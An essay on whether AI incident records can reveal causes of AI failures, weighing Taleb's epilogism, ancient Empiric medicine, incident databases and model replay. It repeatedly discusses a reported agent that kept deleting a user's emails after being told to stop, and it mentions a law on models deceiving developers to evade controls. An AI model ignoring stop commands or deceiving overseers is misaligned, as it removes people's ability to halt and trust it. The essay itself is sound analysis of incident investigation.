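# Can AI incident records show what makes AI systems fail? Taleb's caution about causes in history

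## Taleb's advice on reading history, and the records that AI failures leave

An AI incident record describes an event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Volunteers and international bodies publish these records in searchable databases, companies keep them in internal logs, and regulators have begun to collect them under new laws. Engineers, researchers and officials read them to learn why AI systems fail, so that they can prevent future failures.

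In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts incidents by type, the share of reported incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The share that someone caused on purpose has risen every year. A safety team might conclude that AI systems increasingly fail because people misuse them, and less often because they are weak or brittle, and might move its budget accordingly. Whether the records support that conclusion depends on what they contain and on what sort of causal claim the team is making.

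### What Taleb advises, and what he allows

*The Black Swan* (2007), by the essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is about rare events with very large consequences and the habit of explaining them afterwards as though they had been predictable. In chapter 12, Taleb advises readers of history to get all the knowledge they can and not to "frown on the anecdote", but also not to "draw any causal links". He tells them not to "reverse engineer too much", that is, work back from an outcome to its causes, and to make no "big scientific claims" if they do so anyway. Taleb calls this way of reading epilogism, which he defines in the book's glossary as a theory-free method of "accumulating facts with minimal generalization" while staying conscious of the side effects of causal claims. He gives this advice because he thinks people find stories where there are only sequences of events,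 and because many different pasts could have led to the same present.

The chapter's wording is stricter than the glossary's. In the chapter, Taleb forbids causal links outright, though the same sentence allows for someone who looks for causes modestly. In the glossary, he doesn't forbid causal claims but treats them as having side effects, which a careful person may still decide to accept. An investigator might conclude, for example, that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating other software) wiped a database because it held a password it did not need. Under the outright ban, she has broken the rule. Under the glossary's wording, she may make the claim, provided she keeps in mind that if she is wrong, the company will withdraw the password, declare the matter closed and leave the real fault in place.

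The milder reading seems better. Parrish, in *How to Avoid Getting Tricked By the Past*, an essay for TIME, does not entirely share Taleb's view, but he too summarizes the advice as avoiding "large theoretical or scientific claims". Taleb's next chapter also supports the milder reading. He disagrees there with Bertrand Russell, who wanted people to train themselves to withhold judgment when they lack evidence. Taleb thinks people cannot do that and should not strain to. He says they should let themselves be fooled in small matters and avoid depending on large predictions that could hurt them.

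Even in its strict wording, Taleb's advice allows two uses of history. He calls one of them "negative confirmation" and considers it invaluable, because history can show that a claim is false. He shares with the philosopher Karl Popper the view that "You can be more confident about disconfirmation than confirmation." For example, a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

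AI incidents can refute general claims about AI systems. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from February 2026 in which an agent running on the software OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. If the report is accurate, it refutes the claim that such agents always halt when their users tell them to, even if nobody knows why the agent carried on. Claims about causes can be refuted in the same way. One well-documented case without an attacker would refute the claim that agents do damage only when an attacker feeds them a malicious instruction. But a single case can refute only claims that say "always", "never" or "only", not those that say "usually" or "rarely". This is a serious limit, because most claims worth making about AI failures are of the second kind.

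The other use of history that Taleb permits is as a source of custom, which the ancient sceptics he admires treated only as a default basis for action. A company that makes its AI agents ask a human before deleting anything can keep that rule because it has always had it and the results have been tolerable, even if it has no theory of why agents delete things.

Taleb thinks people can learn about causes, but he objects to one source of that knowledge, stories told after the event. Bennett (2014), in *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, a historian's review of Taleb's book, quotes his advice to "favour experimentation over storytelling, experience over history, and clinical knowledge over theory".

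### The Greek doctors behind the word

Taleb borrowed the term from Menodotus of Nicomedia, a Greek doctor of the early second century CE, and from the Empiric school of medicine to which he belonged. Later writers traced the school to Acron of Akragas in the fifth century BCE but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Galen*, there may have been no medical empiricism as such before Serapion, two centuries later. The Empirics long argued with doctors they called Dogmatists or Rationalists, who held that a doctor should reason his way to the hidden causes of a disease and choose the treatment accordingly. The Empirics replied that experience was enough to choose a treatment.

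The Empirics recognized three sources of experience: what a doctor had seen himself, what other doctors reported seeing, and what the school called transition to the similar, which meant trying in an unfamiliar case what had worked in the case most like it. The third was the most controversial, according to Kupreeva in *Galen's Empiricist Background*. The study is about a work the physician Galen wrote before he was twenty, based on a two-day debate between his Rationalist teacher Pelops and an Empiric named Philip.

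The Empirics had rules for drawing conclusions from experience. They accepted what they called a theorem only after seeing a thing many times, and they graded it by how often the result followed: always, for the most part, half of the time, or rarely. A doctor also had to know how often the contrary had happened. The Rationalist in Galen's debate asked how many times counted as "very many times". He argued that if one observation is too few, and one more never turns too few into enough, then no number can be enough. Anyone who counts AI incidents faces the same problem in deciding when a count becomes a pattern.

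Epilogism was the kind of reasoning that the Empirics allowed themselves. Menodotus's own books are lost, so we know what he meant by it only through reports such as Galen's, whose Empiric speaker the reader may imagine as Menodotus, Serapion or one other member of the school. On this account, epilogism deals with evident things, including things that nobody has seen yet but somebody could. Its rival, analogism, is reasoning from evident things to things that nobody can ever observe. If two doctors disagree over whether a patient has an abscess in the bladder, the question belongs to epilogism, because a surgeon can cut and look. But they might also disagree over whether a swelling comes from a hot substance flowing into the organ or from atoms blocking its pores. Nothing that anyone could see in the second century would settle that, and the Empiric advises doctors to leave such questions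 alone.

He applies the same distinction to treatment. One doctor says that nobody should talk to patients who have lost their memory, because the illness is an inflammation of the membrane around the brain and movement is bad for inflamed organs. Another says that he has often sat with such patients, and that they got worse whenever he failed to rouse them and keep them awake. Only the second practises epilogism. That doctor has no theory of the brain, but he has reached a view about what helps that most people today would call causal. The school also accepted some talk of causes. As Kupreeva notes, its stock answer to the Rationalists was that an Empiric knows the causes that precede an illness by remembering what he has observed.

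Scholars disagree about who brought the word "epilogism" into medicine. Epicurus had already made it a technical term in philosophy, though its exact meaning in his writings is also disputed. The usual view is that Menodotus adopted it for the Empirics, but the passage supporting this is problematic, and some scholars instead credit Heraclides of Tarentum, who lived about two centuries earlier. Kupreeva finds the case for Heraclides "not implausible". The date matters less here than the meaning, because Taleb's epilogism is much stricter than either man's would have been.

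The Empirics distinguished what people can observe from what they cannot, whereas Taleb distinguishes facts from causal links, including links that somebody could check. The Empirics also generalised, attached frequencies to their generalisations, and carried remedies over to similar cases. Taleb wants as little generalisation as possible, and in a footnote to the same chapter he warns against naïve analogies such as the one between the United States and ancient Rome. He would have history be a set of accounts "to be enjoyed with minimal theorizing", while the Empirics had patients to treat. A safety engineer dealing with a faulty agent is closer to the Empirics' position than to that of Taleb's reader.

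For AI failures, the older line between what can be checked and what can only be inferred looks more useful. An investigator can look up whether an agent's password permitted deletion, but she can mostly only infer that the model "wanted to please its user." More causes can be checked as instruments improve. A modern scan can show the inflamed membrane that Galen's Empiric thought nobody could verify, and better tools for looking inside models may reveal some of their workings.

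But the Empirics' approach had a weakness, which Galen, who held that medicine needs both reason and experience, criticized in later life. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the problem, a doctor who knows only that a remedy has worked cannot tell whether a slight change in circumstances matters, because that depends on how the remedy works. An engineer whose fix worked on last year's model faces the same problem with every new release.

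### Databases, near-miss logs and deployment histories

AI failures leave three main kinds of record, and they differ in what they hold.

The most familiar records are public databases such as the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with help from the public. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, or about four reports per incident. By the end of July, its incident numbers had reached 1,618. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. The editors list anticipated harms separately as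 "issues", and file similar events involving the same system as "variants" of one incident.

A recorded incident isn't necessarily a failure of the AI. Of the 148 entries that the editors added between May and July 2026, Atherton placed 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations. In most of those, the software did what its user wanted. Another 18 involved vehicles, robots and other physical machines, and 11 involved agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. Atherton warns against using the sizes of these groups to measure how often each harm occurs. Still, they show that anyone studying why AI systems fail must first set aside a large part of the records.

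Other collections define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) includes sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident more narrowly, as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. But its monitor also lists hazards and draws on news articles, so it is far larger than the others. In mid-September 2026 the OECD page showed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One of the newest entries recorded only a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats to national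 security.

The MIT tracker, the source of the claim about capability and robustness, takes its reports from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, a language model sorts these reports under five classification schemes, one of them causal. Agreement between the tracker and the database would not be independent evidence, because both use the same reports.

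Regulators' records are newer and narrower. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" requires realised harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the provider must report it within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's law SB 53 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report some deception by a model even if nobody is harmed. This applies when the model deceives the developer in order to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

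A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AI Incident Database includes this event, but a register limited to realised harm would not. The word "incident" can be confusing here because in aviation it means something close to a near miss. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Aviation and other mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI, so a near-miss log is usually whatever a company chooses to keep for itself.

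The main argument for keeping such records also comes from aviation. The AI Incident Database credits much of aviation's safety to the industry's shared archive of accidents and incidents, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. This argument may well be right, but it is a fairly big causal claim drawn from history, so a strict follower of Taleb could not use it to justify building the database.

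A deployment history records a system's operation over time, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. Those ordinary runs can be compared with the bad ones, which a database of failures does not allow. The history can also contain what users asked, what an agent did in response, when somebody changed its permissions, and which safeguards the company had approved. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems hold most of this material, and privacy limits how much they can store or share. Failures also have to be found within a long log. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

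### Four claims that a record may have to support

People use these records to support claims of very different strength. The case of the agent that targeted Summer Yue's emails can illustrate all of them.

The most modest claim is that something happened, for example that the agent kept trying to delete emails after its user had told it to stop. Logs, screenshots and witnesses can establish this, and negative confirmation requires nothing more.

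A single-case causal claim names a factor that caused a particular incident. Suppose an investigator blames the lack of an off switch outside the model, so that "stop" reached the agent as just one more message. Her claim implies that the agent would have stopped if there had been such a switch. In Bennett's example, "The window broke because she threw a stone" implies that without the stone the window would have stayed whole. Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened otherwise a counterfactual, and for many purposes it is what people mean by a cause.

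The test has a known flaw, which Bennett also describes. If someone else had been standing by with a second stone, the window would have broken anyway, even though her stone was the one that broke it. Software often has the same problem. If two faulty scripts would each have erased a file, and one happens to run first, repairing that one would not have saved the file. Counterfactuals also become less certain the further they are from the failure. We can say fairly safely what an agent would have done with an off switch, but much less safely what its maker would have built if a rival had not released a product that spring.

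A general causal claim covers many cases. An example is the claim that agents without an outside switch are more likely to ignore a command to stop. In this kind of claim, a cause is something that changes the probability of an outcome, and Bennett thinks historians tend to treat causes this way in practice. This definition suits language models because the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different runs.

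A general claim about what causes failures can be true even when the same claim about a single case is false, and vice versa. Missing switches might cause trouble across thousands of agents, while this agent carried on because of an unrelated bug. Or the missing switch might have been decisive here, but only through a coincidence that will never recur. An investigator therefore has to prove each claim separately.

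The claim that needs the most evidence is how much a factor raises the risk. Suppose that in every thousand runs where someone tells an agent to stop, agents without the switch ignore the command in ten and agents with the switch ignore it in two. The switch then cuts the risk by 80%, or prevents eight failures per thousand such runs. Someone who knows only about the failures can't calculate either figure, because both depend on exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

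Taleb's strict wording rules out all three causal claims. His milder wording applies most strongly to the general ones, since those are the "big scientific claims", and leaves room for a careful finding about one incident. One of the general claims is that AI systems fail less and less often from a lack of capability or robustness. The tracker's figures do not establish this, because they are shares of a total whose make-up has changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, after a dramatic rise since 2022. If one year had 100 reported incidents, 40 of them caused by systems that were not good enough, and another year had the same 100 plus 100 deepfake scams, the share caused by inadequate systems would fall from 40 per cent to 20, even though their number had not changed. Finding out whether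 the systems had become more robust would require knowing how much people used them in each year, which an incident database does not record.

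## Deciding how far Taleb's caution applies to AI systems

Figures on how much people used AI systems each year would correct the tracker's shares. They would not remove Taleb's doubts about causes in history, because he thinks people would misread even a much fuller record. Bennett sorts Taleb's reasons into four arguments: many stories fit the same facts, reasoning back from an outcome is far harder than reasoning forward to it, the record leaves out much of what happened, and "an event" is a poor thing to explain when its size matters most. Taleb had wars, markets and revolutions in mind. The important difference with an AI system is that its central part is a stored program, and whoever holds the program can run it again.

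### Many stories fit the same facts

Taleb's main argument is that a causal story's fit with the facts is no reason to believe it. His reasons are that people can find several such stories to fit almost any sequence of events, and that a well-told story convinces them whether or not it is true. He calls the urge to fit such stories the narrative fallacy, and in his *Glossary* he names data mining as its statistical version. This is a fair warning to anyone who sorts a thousand AI incidents by fifty attributes and reports whichever pattern stands out.

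One of Taleb's examples is Hannibal, the Carthaginian general whom Rome defeated in 202 BC. Taleb says that nobody knows why Hannibal lost. According to Bennett, Gene Callahan disagreed. In *History is Not Historicism*, Callahan (2009) pointed to a good theory based on evidence, that Rome kept its allies, and declared the mystery resolved. Bennett thinks this misses Taleb's point. Taleb accepts that such theories exist, but doubts that anyone can know whether they are true. He argues that if Hannibal had won, historians would have explained the victory just as convincingly from the same evidence. Callahan, a determinist, would not concede that Hannibal might have won, because he believes that the same causes could have had only one effect. Neither man can prove his starting assumption, since nobody can rerun the war.

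Investigators can sometimes rerun an incident that involves a language model. One agent reportedly went on trying to delete Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop. Its developer could restore the same model and instructions, with a copy of the same inbox, and run the episode a hundred times. The runs can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent ignores the command in all hundred runs, Callahan's picture fits the case. If it ignores the command in thirty, it could easily have stopped, and an investigator who explains why it was bound to carry on is claiming too much. She can still look for what makes the agent ignore the command more or less often.

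Even without such runs, Taleb's thought experiment is a useful check on explanations. An investigator might write that the agent carried on because its instructions told it to finish the job. She should ask whether she would have cited the same instructions to explain a good outcome, perhaps by writing that they kept the agent's task clear. If so, she does not yet have much reason to believe her explanation.

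Taleb also relies on the fact that nobody predicted these events. He thinks that a causal account written afterwards makes them look more predictable than they were. Callahan answers, and Bennett agrees, that historians study a "future" that has already happened, so they know things that nobody could have known in advance. On 11 October 1999, a pilot named Chris Phatswe destroyed Air Botswana's fleet. The airline had no reason to expect it, but anyone can now say that the causes were Phatswe's decision and, presumably, poor security. Bennett adds that Taleb's definition of randomness supports this reply. If randomness in practice is only missing information, an event can be random beforehand and explicable afterwards, because the event itself supplies information.

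This reply succeeds. A company that did not foresee a failure may still find out what caused it. But extra information only reduces the number of explanations that fit, and several may remain. Bennett answers that natural scientists have the same problem, and that they choose the best available explanation and then test it. He reminds Taleb that for Popper, whom Taleb admires, the origin of a hypothesis matters much less than how it fares when tested. Historians test one another's explanations until most of them agree, which often takes decades. Engineers seldom have that long, since a company may retire a model within a year or two, but they can run some tests in minutes while the model still exists.

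Callahan also defends historians on the grounds that they look for the causes of unique facts among earlier facts, much as an astronomer explains a particular supernova. He says that anyone who tried to construct universal laws of history would be on "a fool's errand". Callahan (2011), in *A Piece of Detailed Research*, distinguishes the specialized studies that professional historians write for one another, which he considers highly reliable, from popular histories, whose broad causal explanations he considers little more than opinion. He quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who thought that people who had deduced from general principles why the Reformation must have happened would be surprised by a close study of how Martin Luther came to his decision.

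The comparison with AI incidents is fairly direct. A team that spends weeks on one failure, with access to the logs and the people involved, is doing the kind of work Callahan trusts. An analyst who generalises from a thousand short summaries and news reports is closer to the popular historian. So Callahan's defence supports careful causal claims about single cases, but not general claims such as "agents fail because of X".

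However, he gives up more than he needs to. The claim that agents without an outside off switch are more likely to ignore a command to stop is general, but it isn't a universal law, and Bennett's view that causes change probabilities allows such claims. Bennett says that if history ran again from 1996, the terrorists who attacked the United States on 11 September 2001 might have picked another target, their organisation might have broken up, or somebody might have caught the hijackers in time. In his view, the decision to attack and the lack of certain precautions were still causes. Bennett argues that Taleb must accept such causes, given what Taleb says about randomness and missing knowledge. If Taleb accepts them, he can no longer reject an explanation on the ground that nobody could have used it to predict the event. He can still insist that a story which merely fits the facts needs a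 test.

### The ice cube, the puddle and the one-line program

The next argument, in *The Black Swan*, comes from a thought experiment that Taleb borrowed from two friends, Aaron Brown and Paul Wilmott. Someone with an ice cube and the right models can predict very precisely how it will melt, but someone with only a puddle can imagine infinitely many ice cubes that might have left it, and there may never have been an ice cube at all. Taleb calls reasoning from the cube to the puddle the forward process, and the reverse the backward process. He concludes that people who study history cannot work out causes with any precision, because they have only the puddle and the backward process is much harder.

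Taleb then gives the example of a butterfly in India, where one wingbeat may set off an American hurricane two years later. Someone who starts from the hurricane faces "billions of billions" of equally small events that could have produced it. This is a separate difficulty from the puddle's, although Taleb presents the butterfly as a more complex version of the puddle. The puddle is hard to explain because the investigator doesn't know the earlier state of the world. An investigator who knew every detail of the world before the hurricane might still be unable to say which one mattered.

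His third example is the tent map, a one-line computer program that produces numbers that look random. Taleb says that anyone who knows the equation can predict the sequence, but that it is almost impossible for a person to recover the equation from the numbers. He adds that the history of the world is far more complicated than this program.

The example does not quite show what Taleb wants. In its standard form, the program takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it if it is below one half. Otherwise, the program subtracts the number from 1 and doubles the result. Repeating this from 0.23 gives 0.46, 0.92, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88 and 0.24. Each number has exactly one successor, but almost every number has two possible predecessors. The final 0.24 could have come from 0.88, as it did here, or from 0.12. Each of those could also have come from two numbers, so there are four candidates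 two steps back and 1,024 candidates ten steps back. Taleb is right that the earlier state has become ambiguous, as it has with the puddle.

A log that records only whether the number was above or below one half at each step removes the ambiguity by leaving exactly one possible starting point. The log also makes the backward process more accurate than the forward one. A small error in the starting number doubles at every step forwards, making it about a thousand times as large after ten steps, while an error in the final number halves at every step backwards with the log.

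Recovering the equation is also easier than Taleb suggests. Anyone who plots each number from the tent map against the next will see the points fall on two straight lines that meet in a peak. His broader point has better support in computer science. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that would print a given output, and Aaronson, in *The Quest for Randomness*, notes that it is uncomputable. No general method can therefore find the shortest program for every output. But an investigator only needs a method that works on the failure she is investigating.

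The developer of an AI system is also in a better position than the person in Taleb's example, because the developer has the program and can run it on any input to see what comes out. However, a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why it did something just by reading them. An outside researcher who has only a chatbot's replies is much closer to the person guessing at the equation. Taleb himself says that such differences matter. He writes that the sex of an unborn child is random to him but not to a doctor who has done an ultrasound.

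Bennett argues that Taleb's puddle analogy exaggerates how much information about the past is lost. He thinks a historian's evidence is more like a partly collapsed old house or a mouldy apple, from which someone can recover a good deal, at least about what is more probable. Computer systems often leave better evidence. When an agent deletes a database, the agent's log may contain the command, the server may have a record of receiving it, and the previous night's backup may show what was deleted.

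In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002) gives a reason to expect such abundance. She rejects the view that sciences of the past, such as geology and palaeontology, are inferior because they cannot test their hypotheses in a laboratory. Her argument rests on what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. Past events usually leave many traces, and a small part of that evidence is enough to establish that the event occurred. A small part of what came before an event is seldom enough to establish that it would occur, because an event usually needs many earlier conditions to be in place together. A broken window leaves glass on the floor, a draught, a stone in the room and perhaps a neighbour who heard the crash, and someone hiding the breakage would have to deal with all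 of them.

*Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, an essay from SERC, an American science education centre, describes how researchers use this surplus. They look for a "smoking gun", a trace that can decide between competing hypotheses. For example, scientists had several theories about why the dinosaurs died out until geologists found a thin layer of rock rich in iridium, a metal much more common in meteorites than in the Earth's crust. They also found grains of quartz that a violent shock had deformed. Both traces strongly supported an impact.

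*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), a reply to Cleland, accepts Lewis's asymmetry for the sake of argument but denies that Cleland's conclusion follows. It argues that the present may determine what happened even though people cannot tell which of two pasts is the true one, so overdetermination is compatible with "epistemic" underdetermination. This seems right, because after an AI failure, a company may have overwritten the log that would have settled the matter, or two explanations may leave the same traces. For example, an agent that misread the word "stop" could send exactly the same commands to the mail server as one that understood it and went on anyway.

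So Bennett and Cleland are right that past events often leave far more evidence than the puddle in Taleb's example, but that doesn't guarantee the evidence can answer a particular question. The investigator has to check which traces survive and whether they would look different if a rival explanation were true.

Taleb's butterfly example, in which a tiny change has a large effect, is harder to dismiss. A complete log records the starting state, but an agent's instructions and the documents it reads may run to many thousands of words, and changing any of them could change what it does next. An investigator can test the changes one at a time. But if deleting a comma makes the agent stop in one run, she has only found a tiny change that mattered in that run, and advice about commas won't prevent other failures. A factor is worth naming as a cause if changing it alters how often the failure happens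 over many runs.

### What the record leaves out

Taleb's argument from silent evidence applies when a record preserves some outcomes and loses others. A feature common among the preserved cases may have been just as common among the lost ones, so nobody can learn from the preserved cases alone what produced the outcome. Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, illustrates this with two books about how millionaires got rich, which reported that millionaires work hard and take risks. The books left out what Taleb calls the "cemetery", the people who went bankrupt, many of whom had also worked hard and taken risks.

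AI incident records leave out the successes, rather than the failures that history tends to leave out. Suppose that nine in ten of the agents in a database of damaging incidents had permission to delete files. This would not suggest that the permission contributed to the damage if nine in ten of the agents that caused no trouble also had it.

Historians know about this problem. Bennett cites E. P. Thompson, who in 1963 set out to rescue history's losers from "the enormous condescension of posterity", and says historians have moved steadily since then towards studying the whole human past. But Bennett admits that this does not refute Taleb, because information about the winners usually survives better.

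In the talk that accompanies his 2004 article, Taleb calls silent evidence the "soft problem" of randomness and says that academics know how to solve it, though the solution is hard to carry out. His "hard problem" is that nobody observes probabilities directly, and that for some kinds of event, a single huge observation can overturn everything inferred from the earlier ones. The objection from silent evidence is about incomplete data, so a company that keeps its full deployment history can answer much of it.

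Taleb's caution also affects some claims much more than others. An investigator can find out whether an agent needed its password to wipe a particular database without looking at the thousands of other agents that hold similar passwords. But she has to look at those agents to find out whether such passwords make accidents more common.

### When the size of the event matters most

Taleb's remaining argument is that knowing why a war broke out does not explain how large it became. If historians found out why the First World War broke out, they still would not know why it lasted four years, bankrupted states and destroyed empires. Because wars have no typical size, and size is what makes a war important, he concludes that explaining "a war" explains very little.

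Bennett finds this useful, though not new to historians, who have often traced the scale of that war to what happened after it began, such as each side's growing ambitions and its desire to make up for its losses. He also thinks Taleb overstates the case, because during the Cold War a sound warning that something would probably start a superpower war would have been extremely valuable, even if nobody could say how large the war would be.

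The part of the argument that still applies to AI incidents is the practical distinction between what caused an error and what made it damaging. Suppose an agent issues the same mistaken command in two companies. One restores its files from a backup within an hour, while the other has no backup and loses a year of work. The model may have caused the mistaken command, but the difference in damage comes from the companies' backups. A database that counts each case as one incident hides that difference, and a team that asks only why the model went wrong may miss the cheapest remedy.

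The argument also limits what people can infer from many small failures. A few hundred incidents will give a good idea of the average harm from AI agents if that harm varies within narrow bounds, as people's height does. But if harm is distributed more like book sales, where one title can outsell thousands of others combined, the incidents so far may be little help in predicting the largest one to come. Explaining a hundred deleted inboxes would not by itself explain, or rule out, an accident that brings down a bank.

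### Taleb's own causal explanations

Taleb has not kept to the strict form of his advice. In 2011, after Hosni Mubarak fell from power in Egypt, he and the political economist Mark Blyth published "The Black Swan of Cairo" in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that governments that suppress ordinary political ups and downs let hidden risks build up until the system explodes, and that American support for authoritarian regimes had pushed Egypt in that direction. According to Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, a set of reader's notes on the article, they criticised commentators who had blamed the riots on rising commodity prices. They wrote that it would be foolish to blame the collapse of a sand pile on the last grain of sand when the fault lies in the structure of the pile.

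This is a fairly ambitious causal explanation of a historical event. Bennett notes that it closely resembles historians' explanations of revolutions, in which long-term causes make an upheaval likely and a short-term catalyst sets it off. He traces that pattern back to Thucydides. He also points out that Taleb argues against it elsewhere. Niall Ferguson had shown from bond prices that investors did not expect the First World War, and Taleb took this to discredit historians' accounts of rising tension in the years before it. But long-term tensions can exist without alarming investors at any particular moment, as they could in Cairo. Similarly, an uneventful log from the week before an AI failure does not show that the system was sound that week.

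Taleb makes causal claims about history elsewhere too. When an interviewer for The Global Observatory asked him why Lebanon was more stable than Syria, he answered, "Centralization by the Ba'ath party destroyed Syria." In his article on the attacks of 11 September, he wrote that if a terrorist attack had seemed conceivable the day before, it would probably not have happened, because fighter jets would have been on alert and cockpit doors would have had locks. This is a causal claim about a single case, supported by a counterfactual. Even the thesis that rare events shape history needs some causal knowledge, because saying that an event had a large impact requires saying what it caused.

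On a more charitable reading, Taleb may object only to explaining an event by its trigger, while allowing people to study what made the system fragile. He tells The Global Observatory that historians confuse catalysts with causes. If a fragile bridge is going to collapse, he says, it makes no sense to study the truck that might bring it down, and people should build a safer bridge instead. Value Investing World (2014) quotes a later article in which he says that one cannot predict what events will befall a country, but "one can predict how events will affect a country". This fits his preference for the forward process, since an engineer can load a bridge, or a model of one, and watch what happens.

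Fragility explains a bridge collapse more convincingly than it explains the fall of Mubarak's government in Egypt, because engineers can test a bridge's strength before it fails and nobody ran a comparable test on the government. The main evidence that the government was fragile is that it fell, and inferring fragility from the fall repeats the backward reasoning Taleb warns about. His best evidence is a claim in *The Black Swan*, published four years before the Arab uprisings, that quiet dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy, for all its political turmoil. Syria descended into civil war, but Saudi Arabia did not. Two countries cannot establish a theory about risk, but a claim that could have turned out wrong deserves more credit than an explanation written after the result was known.

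Taleb's article on the 11 September attacks also conflicts with the milder form of epilogism. He published it in The New York Times in April 2004, while a commission was investigating the attacks. The commission had to give a "full and complete accounting" of them and recommend ways to prevent more. Taleb thought this mandate would lead it into "excessive and naïve specificity". He wrote that people who escape a tiger in a cave learn to avoid that cave, but the worst surprises do not repeat themselves, so an inquiry should look for general lessons. Three years later, however, he defined epilogism as a method of minimal generalization.

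Lessons about being prepared are hard to separate from theories about why things happen, though Taleb could say that he wanted general lessons of the first kind and opposes generalizations of the second. The most important lesson he draws in 2004 is that society should reward people for thinking the impossible and stop ridiculing them. That is good advice only if ridicule contributes to disasters, a general causal claim for which he offers little evidence.

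Both warnings are still useful to people who investigate AI failures. If a company responds to the deleted emails by taking away that agent's access to email, it has drawn too narrow a lesson, and its next agent may send payments that nobody approved. If the company concludes that language models cannot follow instructions, it has drawn a much broader lesson than one incident supports. A lesson between these extremes is that an agent might not obey a typed command to stop. This also applies to the agent that sends payments, and someone can test that agent for the problem before it goes into service.

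Taleb also says in the 2004 article that an inquiry assigning blame should compare any negligence it finds with the normal rate of negligence at the time, including negligence about dangers that never materialised. His critics do not dispute this. Hindsight makes the neglected danger look more obvious than it was. An investigator who finds that a company ignored a warning before an incident should therefore find out how many similar warnings it ignored without consequence.

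### Which parts of an AI failure can be run again

Taleb writes in *The Black Swan* that physicists and engineers generally use the forward process, and that people use the backward process in "nonrepeatable, nonexperimental historical approaches". This distinction depends on whether anyone can repeat the event or experiment on it, not on whether the field is a science. Geology and palaeontology are sciences, though much of what they study will never happen again. In most AI failures, people can repeat or experiment on some parts but not others.

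Some AI failures can be studied almost entirely by experiment, as in engineering. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case in reply to a lawyer's question. If the developer has kept that version of the model, the question, any earlier conversation and the settings, it has nearly everything that produced the reply. It can ask the question a thousand times, reword it, or remove part of the conversation, and count the invented cases. Taleb's doubts about the backward process matter little here, because the developer can look for the cause by running forward experiments. The doubts matter more if the developer has deleted the model, and they also apply to the lawyer, who never had a copy of it.

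The same developer would find it much harder to explain why the model invents court cases at all. The answer lies partly in the model's training, which a developer could in principle repeat with different data. Retraining the largest models would cost so much that researchers usually experiment on smaller ones and hope the results carry over. In that respect, the researchers resemble the Empiric doctors, who treated an unfamiliar case with what had worked in a similar one.

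Developers can rerun only part of an incident involving an agent. The email agent's developer can run it again on a copy of the inbox, and Summer Yue's recorded messages still make sense as replies as long as the agent does what it did before. Once an altered version does something different, nobody knows what she would have typed. The live web creates the same difficulty, because pages change and other people's software responds to what the agent does. A robotaxi company can feed a car's recorded sensor data back into its driving software and learn what the software would have decided. But if the car now brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would have reacted, so the company has to rely on a simulation.

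Replay helps least with failures in which the model did what somebody asked. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a clerk to transfer money, running the voice generator again will confirm that it can clone voices, but not why the clerk believed the call or why the bank let the payment through. Among the AI Incident Database's additions in mid-2026, scams and political influence operations were nearly twice as numerous as incidents in the groups covering physical machines and agents, where replay is more likely to help. By this rough count, a good part of the public record is history in Taleb's sense, even though it concerns software.

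Taleb's caution also applies to decisions inside organisations, because they can't be rerun. If a company released an agent without an outside off switch, its managers may have been rushing to match a competitor, or they may never have considered the danger. An investigator has to work from documents and people's memories, as Callahan's specialists do, and ask what else could have produced the same evidence. Her answer may be well supported, but it will not be as strong as a result from a thousand runs of an AI system, and a report that presents both with the same confidence will mislead its readers.

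Experiments are sometimes possible even when an event cannot be repeated. A company cannot rerun last Tuesday's failure, but it can give a random half of next month's users an agent with an off switch and compare the results. That would test the general claim about switches, though it would not explain last Tuesday's failure. The company can do this because it may run a million copies of the same agent, an option that historians of the Punic Wars don't have when they study Hannibal.

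Whether engineers can study a failure by experiment also depends on what people store. If a company saves the web pages its agent read, engineers can load them again as inputs. If it saves only the final error message, engineers have to infer the cause from an outcome that many different causes could have produced. The company decides what to save before the failure, usually without knowing which details will matter.

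## Checking how incidents got into the record

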